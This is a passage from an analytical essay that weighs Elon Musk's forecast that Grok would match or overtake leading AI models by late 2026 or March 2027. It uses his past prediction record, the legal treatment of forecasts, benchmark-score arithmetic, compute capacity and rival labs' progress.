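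Greenberg and M. found 43 of Musk's predictions whose deadlines had passed. Seven of them (16%) came true on time, including two of the 17 about Tesla and cars and two of the 10 about SpaceX. The only one about AI failed.

Hudson Labs (2026) lists Tesla forecasts with sources. Of the 44 forecasts with known results that Musk made between February 2019 and January 2022, eight (18%) came true by their deadlines. The list is strict. It counts Musk's statement that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries in 2020 as a miss, although Tesla delivered 499,550.

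It also shows the same split as the Grok table. All ten forecasts of what self-driving would be able to do failed, including one of a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. But a limited test version came out on 20 October 2020, the day Musk had forecast. He also made a forecast about first place, expecting the Model Y to be the world's best-selling vehicle in 2022, and it reached that position in 2023.

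Musk's Mars forecasts are harder to score. In 2011 he forecast a landing within about ten years, which journalists often cite as a failure, but NDTV quotes him as adding "worst case 15 to 20 years", which extends the forecast to 2031. Other dates have passed, including 2018, when SpaceX planned to send an uncrewed Dragon capsule to Mars. Musk cancelled that project in 2017 (Universe Magazine's *Chronicles of space promises*).

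Musk's Mars forecasts are a poor comparison for his Grok forecasts, because a Mars mission takes many years and has launch windows about 26 months apart, while a lab can release a new model every few weeks. His self-driving forecasts are a closer comparison, because they also depend on a trained model becoming good enough at a date nobody can calculate. However, the performance needed to lead in AI keeps rising as competitors improve, while the target for self-driving stays fixed.

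Under the strict rule, Musk met 3 of his 15 Grok forecasts. That is 20%, within the 16 to 35% range that others have found across his businesses. Some forecasts appear in more than one count, so the counts don't independently confirm each other, but they give no reason to think he is better at forecasting AI than at forecasting the rest of his business.

### Why he forecasts this way

In 2024 Musk wrote that he generally aims for the date by which he has a 50% chance of success, so half his predictions should be late and half early. His predictions have succeeded much less than half the time. If each had a 50% chance and the cases were independent, the chance of seven or fewer successes out of Greenberg and M.'s 43 would be less than 1 in 200,000, and the chance of three or fewer out of the 15 about Grok would be about 2%.

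One explanation is that Musk's dates are targets. Universe Magazine thinks he learned to use forecasts to pressure his team and partners, and that the Dragon capsule might have taken ten years without those forecasts. Dates can also attract money and staff. Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?* (2026) lists a recent $20 billion funding round for xAI and a valuation of $250 billion, which investors wouldn't pay for a company they expected to stay in fourth place. Ara (2026) describes the promises as a carrot Musk dangles in front of people, and links them to a fortune that depends on expectations.

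Alternatively, Musk may believe his forecasts. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025) rejects the idea that he lied about self-driving to raise Tesla's share price, and asks why someone so close to the technology believed what he said. Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that it was better to be "an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right" (*Elon Musk Sure Made Lots of Predictions at Davos*), which is a poor basis for setting dates that other people rely on.

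Musk's conduct in 2026 gives some support both to the view that his forecasts are promotion and to the view that he believes them. In August he publicly praised Grok 4.6 while telling Cursor's staff that his AI unit had fallen behind, which looks like promotion. But someone who only wanted to promote Grok would not have made his public concessions to Anthropic in July and November. He probably believes most of his forecasts when he makes them, and has little reason to check how earlier ones turned out.

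The base rate from Musk's earlier forecasts already includes the effect of whatever motive produced them, so a reader can use it without knowing the motive, as long as his habits stay the same. The motive does affect how much inside knowledge a date reflects, because a sincere estimate draws on what he has seen of the next model in training, while a target may reflect only when he would like to have it.

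### Forecasts from a listed company

SpaceX's listing in June 2026 could change those habits, because anyone can now buy its shares after reading one of Musk's posts. The Information argued in December 2025 that missed deadlines were normal for Musk's companies but that the stakes had risen with their valuations. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* that Altman had accused Musk of selling the public on data centers in space in the short term. Musk answered that they would start flying the following year. Altman was not neutral, since OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own listing the month before.

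US securities law treats a false statement of fact much more harshly than a forecast that turns out wrong. A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, protects a listed company's forecasts if meaningful warnings accompany them, or if the investors who sue can't show that the speaker knew the forecasts were false. It doesn't cover statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering, but SpaceX had completed its offering by September.

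Tesla has benefited from this law. Shareholders sued after the company missed its target of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, and in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021) a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, largely because the statements were protected forecasts.

Musk's best-known legal trouble came from a claim about the present, his 2018 statement that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. No financing was in place. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged him with fraud, and he and Tesla settled for $40 million without admitting wrongdoing (The Daily Beast). Shareholders also sued over the claim. The judge ruled before the trial that it was untrue, but a jury found Musk not liable in 2023.

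Musk's forecasts are still before the courts. flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a hostile but detailed timeline, lists *Morand v. Tesla*, a suit that shareholders filed in August 2025 over robotaxi claims. It also lists a Miami jury's verdict that month against Tesla for about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software. That case was about a product on the road, so it offers little guidance on what Musk may tell investors. Jalopnik reports that Tesla's lawyers have argued in court that the "self-driving" in Full Self-Driving was aspirational. This defence is useful, but it is close to an admission that the promises were targets.

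Musk's September wording would be fairly easy to defend because it includes a hedge and a condition. The listing may not explain this caution, since two months after it he wrote without any hedge that Grok 4.7 would exceed all current models. The clearer change is that he now makes some of his forecasts, including his latest end-of-year deadline for Grok 5, on earnings calls, where a transcript records the wording and the date.

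## What else bears on the six-month forecast

Based only on his earlier forecasts, Musk has perhaps a one-in-seven chance of being right about first place. That base rate doesn't account for a new result from a few weeks before his September 2026 forecast, when an outside firm measured Grok within two points of the best model. Musk also gave reasons to expect more progress, mainly acceleration and computing power, and outsiders can check both at least roughly.

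### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the leader is G₀ points ahead of Grok today. Call the speeds of the leader and of SpaceX v_L and v_S, in points per month, and their accelerations a_L and a_S, in points per month gained each month. After t months the gap is

G(t) = G₀ + (v_L − v_S) × t + ½ × (a_L − a_S) × t²

and Grok draws level when the gap reaches zero. With no acceleration on either side, that takes G₀ / (v_S − v_L) months, and it never happens if the leader is just as fast. Musk is right that acceleration can decide the race, because the formula multiplies it by t². But it is the difference between the two accelerations that counts, and his condition mentions only SpaceX's.

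In mid-August the figures looked excellent for SpaceX. Grok 4.6 was 2 points behind and had gained 5 points in 35 days, or 4.3 per 30-day month. The best score overall had risen by only about a point since June, or 0.5 a month. On those figures, the gap would close in

2 / (4.3 − 0.5) ≈ 0.5 months

which is around 28 August.

Instead, the gap grew. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the tests got harder. On 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked SpaceXAI fourth among the labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Three days later, on the next version of the Index, it gave the two leaders 53 points and listed six models at 47 or above, none of them a Grok. So Grok 4.6 was at least six points behind. August's straight-line projection had failed within three weeks, mostly because it treated the leaders' slow summer as their normal pace. Any projection from later scores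 deserves similar suspicion.

### Whether Grok was speeding up

The scores allow four measurements of Grok's speed, on three versions of the Index:

| Step | Index version | Gain | Days | Points per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 to 4.3 | 4 (April) | 4 | about 52 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 to 4.5 | 4.1.1 | 18 | 69 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.6 | 4.1.1 | 5 | 35 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4.6 to 4.7 | 5.0.1 | 4 | 40 | 3.0 |

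The 52-day figure in the top row is a guess, because Artificial Analysis identifies that version of Grok 4.20 only by the label "0309", which presumably means 9 March.

Only the two middle rows share a version, so only they can be used to calculate acceleration properly. Between the midpoints of their two periods, which are 52 days apart, speed fell by 3.5 points per month, an acceleration of about −2 points per month per month. If each score has an independent error of one point, the typical error in the acceleration is about 0.9, so the slowdown is a bit more than twice that. This is evidence against Musk's forecast, but it isn't overwhelming.

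Musk could reasonably reply that progress accelerated sharply from the first row to the second. Some of that may come from the change of version, but tripling the model's size and training it with Cursor surely helped. But by the time he wrote about a strong second derivative, two more releases had come out, and each had gained less per month than Grok 4.5.

Progress before the spurt looks similar on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok's score rose about 9 points between Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Epoch AI dates three months apart, and then fewer than 2 points in the nine months to Grok 4.3.

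The leaders seem to have sped up. Globaia, which charts the best model's score on Epoch AI's scale, puts GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. The scale fixes GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The best score rose by about 1.0 point a month before GPT-5 and 1.6 a month after it. Part of the speed-up comes from a jump in November, and Globaia leaves open whether that was a one-off or the start of faster growth.

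### Four revisions in three months

Artificial Analysis revised the Index on 6 August, 4 September, 7 September and 27 October. The first revision was minor. The other three replaced much of the test set and raised the weight of private tests, whose questions or answers the labs can't see, from 20% to 40%, then 45%, then 60%.

Grok's standing fell over the same period, but this is weak evidence that SpaceXAI had tuned its models to public tests. Two of Grok's best results come from private tests: AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects, and AutomationBench-AA, which covers routine software work.

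Raschka, who keeps a gallery of 110 language models with their Index scores, found version 5 totals for only 15 of them on 2 November, because Artificial Analysis had re-scored just the newest models. Globaia stopped using the Index for its long-run chart for that reason. The partial re-scoring also means that nobody can yet compute Grok's acceleration on version 5, because the calculation requires three totals and only Grok 4.6 and 4.7 have them, though Grok 4.8 could provide the third.

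Version 5 also stretches the gaps between models. It quadrupled the lead over the best downloadable model. If Grok's gap stretched by the same factor, the 22 points between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra on version 5 would have looked like five or six when Musk made his forecast. That makes his optimism easier to understand but no more accurate, because a uniform stretch multiplies Grok's rate of improvement as well as the gap, so the date when Grok would catch up stays the same.

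### Projections from September

The projection can start on 21 September, the day Grok 4.7 came out. On version 5, Grok 4.7 scores 35 and GPT-6 Astra, the best model released by then, scores 57. Grok's most recent rate of improvement is 3 points a month.

The leading models' measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the end date. By late October, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 58, one point above Astra, which is a gain of about 0.6 points a month. Fable 5.2 then scored 65 in November. Including that release, the best score had risen 8 points in under three months, or about 3 points a month, the same rate as Grok's.

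| Grok gains per month | Leader gains per month | Grok draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | late April 2027 |
| 3 | 0.6 | late June 2027 |
| 3 | 3 | never |
| 3, rising by 1 each month | 0.6 | early February 2027 |
| 3, rising by 1 each month | 3 | early April 2027 |
| 3, rising by 1 each month | 3, rising by 1 each month | never |

The top row assumes that the leader's score stays fixed, which is the right assumption for parity with the September GPT-6. If Grok kept improving at a constant rate, it would be about four months late. To close the 22-point gap by 24 December, its monthly gain would have to rise by 2.6 points every month, reaching 11 points a month by then. Fable 5.1 is an easier target, since it scored no higher than 55 on version 5, but at Grok's constant rate the two-point difference would shorten the delay by only about three weeks.

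Reaching first place by 24 March would take less acceleration because Grok would have more time. It would need an acceleration of about 0.4 if the leaders kept to their pace of September and October, and 1.2 if they kept to their pace through November. Neither figure is absurd, since a lab that went from 2.3 points a month to 7.8 in one spring could presumably do something similar again. But the acceleration would have to last six months, and the only one that can be measured properly from the scores was negative.

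Scores rise in steps, when labs release models, so these dates are all approximate. A single very good Grok model could cross the line months before the trend does.

### Where the missing points are

The weights published by Artificial Analysis make it possible to work out roughly which tests separate Grok 4.7 from GPT-6 Astra. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the Index, for instance, and the firm converts a rating R into a fraction with (R − 500) / 2000. Grok 4.7's rating of 1657 therefore earns it

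(1657 − 500) / 2000 × 15 ≈ 8.7 points

The same calculation gives 3.8 points for command-line work and about 8.3 for factual questions. Business software adds about 3.3, if Grok 4.7 does as well there as Grok 4.6 did. That brings the total to 24 of Grok 4.7's 35 points, from tests that carry 45% of the weight.

So at most 11 points are left for the other tests, including four that together make up half the Index. Astra earns about 29 points on those four alone:

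- **FrontierCode 2.0**, the test of changes to open-source software, gives zero to an attempt that fails any one of the essential checks. Astra scores 42%.
- **Terminal-Bench-Science** has 70 scientific research tasks, and Astra completes 63% of them.
- **CritPt v2** consists of research-level physics problems. The Index uses 40 of the 70, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Astra scores 72%.
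- **HLE-Diamond** is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Astra scores 64%.

At least 18 of the 22 missing points are in science, difficult coding and hard exam questions. This estimate is rough because SpaceXAI reported some of the Grok figures itself, but errors of a point or two wouldn't change the pattern. Grok 4.7 is nearly level on office work, so more progress there won't close the gap. Passing Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had October's top AA-Briefcase rating of 1812, would add barely one point to Grok's total.

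This is a little unfair to Musk, because all four tests were added to the Index or changed a month after he wrote. Still, being "at the level of" GPT-6 ought to include science, and Musk has always emphasized Grok's abilities in physics and engineering.

### Computing power

SpaceX planned to expand its computing power from 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 to 2 gigawatts by the end of the year and 10 in 2027. Epoch AI estimated in September that Colossus 2 alone had 946 megawatts of IT power, more than any other AI data center in operation. This would be a strong argument for the forecast if computing power alone determined who leads in AI.

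Most of that growth comes too late to help by March. If capacity rises evenly from 2 to 10 gigawatts during 2027, it will be just under 4 gigawatts on 24 March. Musk estimates that pre-training a very large model takes about two months, so chips that start work in February could help only with the last stages of a model released in March, or with the next one.

SpaceX also rents out much of its computing capacity. Its agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 chips. Each chip needs between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, depending on its generation and including its share of the surrounding equipment. Together they would draw roughly 450 to 650 megawatts, which is between a third and a half of SpaceX's total in the second quarter.

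This rental counts twice in the formula for the gap, since it lowers SpaceX's speed and raises the speed of the lab in first place. The second effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic could have rented many of those chips from somebody else. The rent also pays for new data centers, which may help Grok in 2028, but it's hard to see how the money helps in a race that ends in March 2027.

The gigawatts in the headlines are a poor guide to the size of the next training run, because only part of that power goes to training Grok. Musk put the share at "maybe 10%", which implies 200 megawatts, enough to run about 100,000 of the newest chips. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, two months of training comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the same as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. Newer number formats might double the figure, and SpaceX can give Grok more than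 10% when it matters.

The rewritten training software may be a better reason for optimism. If it lets SpaceXAI get more out of each chip, the months of rewriting will benefit every later model. But Musk hasn't published figures for the gain, and a one-off improvement would raise Grok's speed only once.

### The rivals' autumn

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders have to take the estimate partly on trust because of Anthropic's redactions, but METR saw more than anyone else outside the company.

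If METR is right, Anthropic's progress is also accelerating, and there is a plausible explanation. Better models speed up the research that produces better models, and the lab with the best model gets the most help. SpaceXAI can use AI for research too, and some of its staff were already coding with Claude in April. But it can buy only the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, while those labs can use stronger ones they haven't released.

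When the leader improves faster, the same delay also leaves a follower further behind. Opus 5 had been first on the Index since at least 6 August, and Musk placed Grok 4.7 only about level with it, so by his own comparison Grok 4.7 arrived at least six weeks late. At double the old pace, the leader makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in three months.

By 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on version 5 of the Index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon next at 50 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Six models from five labs each led at least one of the nine tests, but no Grok model led any. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a slightly better and cheaper successor to Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis wrote that Google was continuing to release models faster. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, took second place on the Index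 behind Fable 5.2.

SpaceXAI's rank among labs doesn't depend on how widely a version spreads the scores. It was tied with OpenAI for second in mid-August, behind Anthropic, and fourth in early September. By early November it was sixth at best, because Google, Moonshot AI and Meta also had models scoring above 35.

Grok had also lost its price advantage, which might otherwise have given Musk a second way to claim the lead. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task. Grok 4.7 at its highest setting costs about six times as much per task and scores 20 points lower.

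### The standing in early December

Grok 4.7 was still the best Grok on general release on 6 December, 76 days after it came out. All the scores below are from version 5 of the Index:

| Model | Score | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | In first place since November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Musk's stated target for Grok 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | The GPT-6 of Musk's September post |
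| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Google's best in late October |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | Anthropic's low-priced model |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | SpaceXAI's best |
| Grok 4.6 | 31 | SpaceXAI's best in August |

Musk's remarks of 14 September, reported by IT之家, help explain the parity forecast. He expected a clear improvement from Grok 4.8 and thought Grok 4.9 might match Astra or Fable. SpaceXAI's last two releases had each taken 35 to 40 days. Two more at that pace would have put Grok 4.9 between 30 November and 10 December, within the "two to three months" he wrote ten days later. The dates fit well enough that he may have multiplied the number of planned models by the usual interval, though this is a guess.

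Grok 4.8 fell behind the plan. In mid-September Musk said that it would finish training that week. More than seven weeks later, on 10 November, he said that it had completed pre-training and entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*. Perhaps in September he meant only pre-training, but then there was a long gap before reinforcement learning began. He attributed the delay partly to the software rewrite, which replaced the widely used packages JAX and SGLang. SpaceXAI had also revised the worked examples that the model learns from before reinforcement learning.

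With 18 days left before the deadline for the parity part of the forecast, Grok 4.8 was still in beta, and Musk had never said that it would match Fable or GPT-6. To do so, it would have to score about 20 points higher than Grok 4.7, which had scored 4 points higher than its own predecessor. The remaining possibility is that SpaceXAI is training a stronger model, Grok 4.9 or Grok 5, and publishes convincing test results before Christmas. That would satisfy the wording of the forecast, but Musk had said nothing to suggest that he was planning it.

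Gene Munster's forecast that Grok would top the Index by January also looks doubtful. He was counting on Grok 4.7, which fell short of his expectations, and Grok 5, which may not come out until February. If his investment firm holds SpaceX shares, he has a financial reason to be optimistic. His agreement with Musk is also weaker evidence for Musk's forecast than it looks, because both men were extrapolating from the events of the same summer.

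SpaceXAI's chance of taking first place now depends almost entirely on Grok 5. Musk's latest dates for it run from 10 January to 10 February 2027, early enough for the March deadline even if it slips by a month. At 6 trillion parameters, it would be almost three times the size he gave for Grok 4.7. When SpaceXAI last tripled the size of its model, with Grok 4.5, the score rose by 16 points on the version then in use, or 18 after a later rescoring. The same gain from 35 would put Grok 5 at 51 to 53, a little above Gemini 4 Argon and below GPT-6 Astra. The gain might be larger this time, because Version 5 spreads scores out more and SpaceXAI may have learned other ways to improve its models since July.

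Grok would have to gain 30 points to match Fable 5.2. If Grok 5 beats Opus 5.5, as Musk says it should, and scores 59, it will still be six points behind a model that Anthropic released in 2026.
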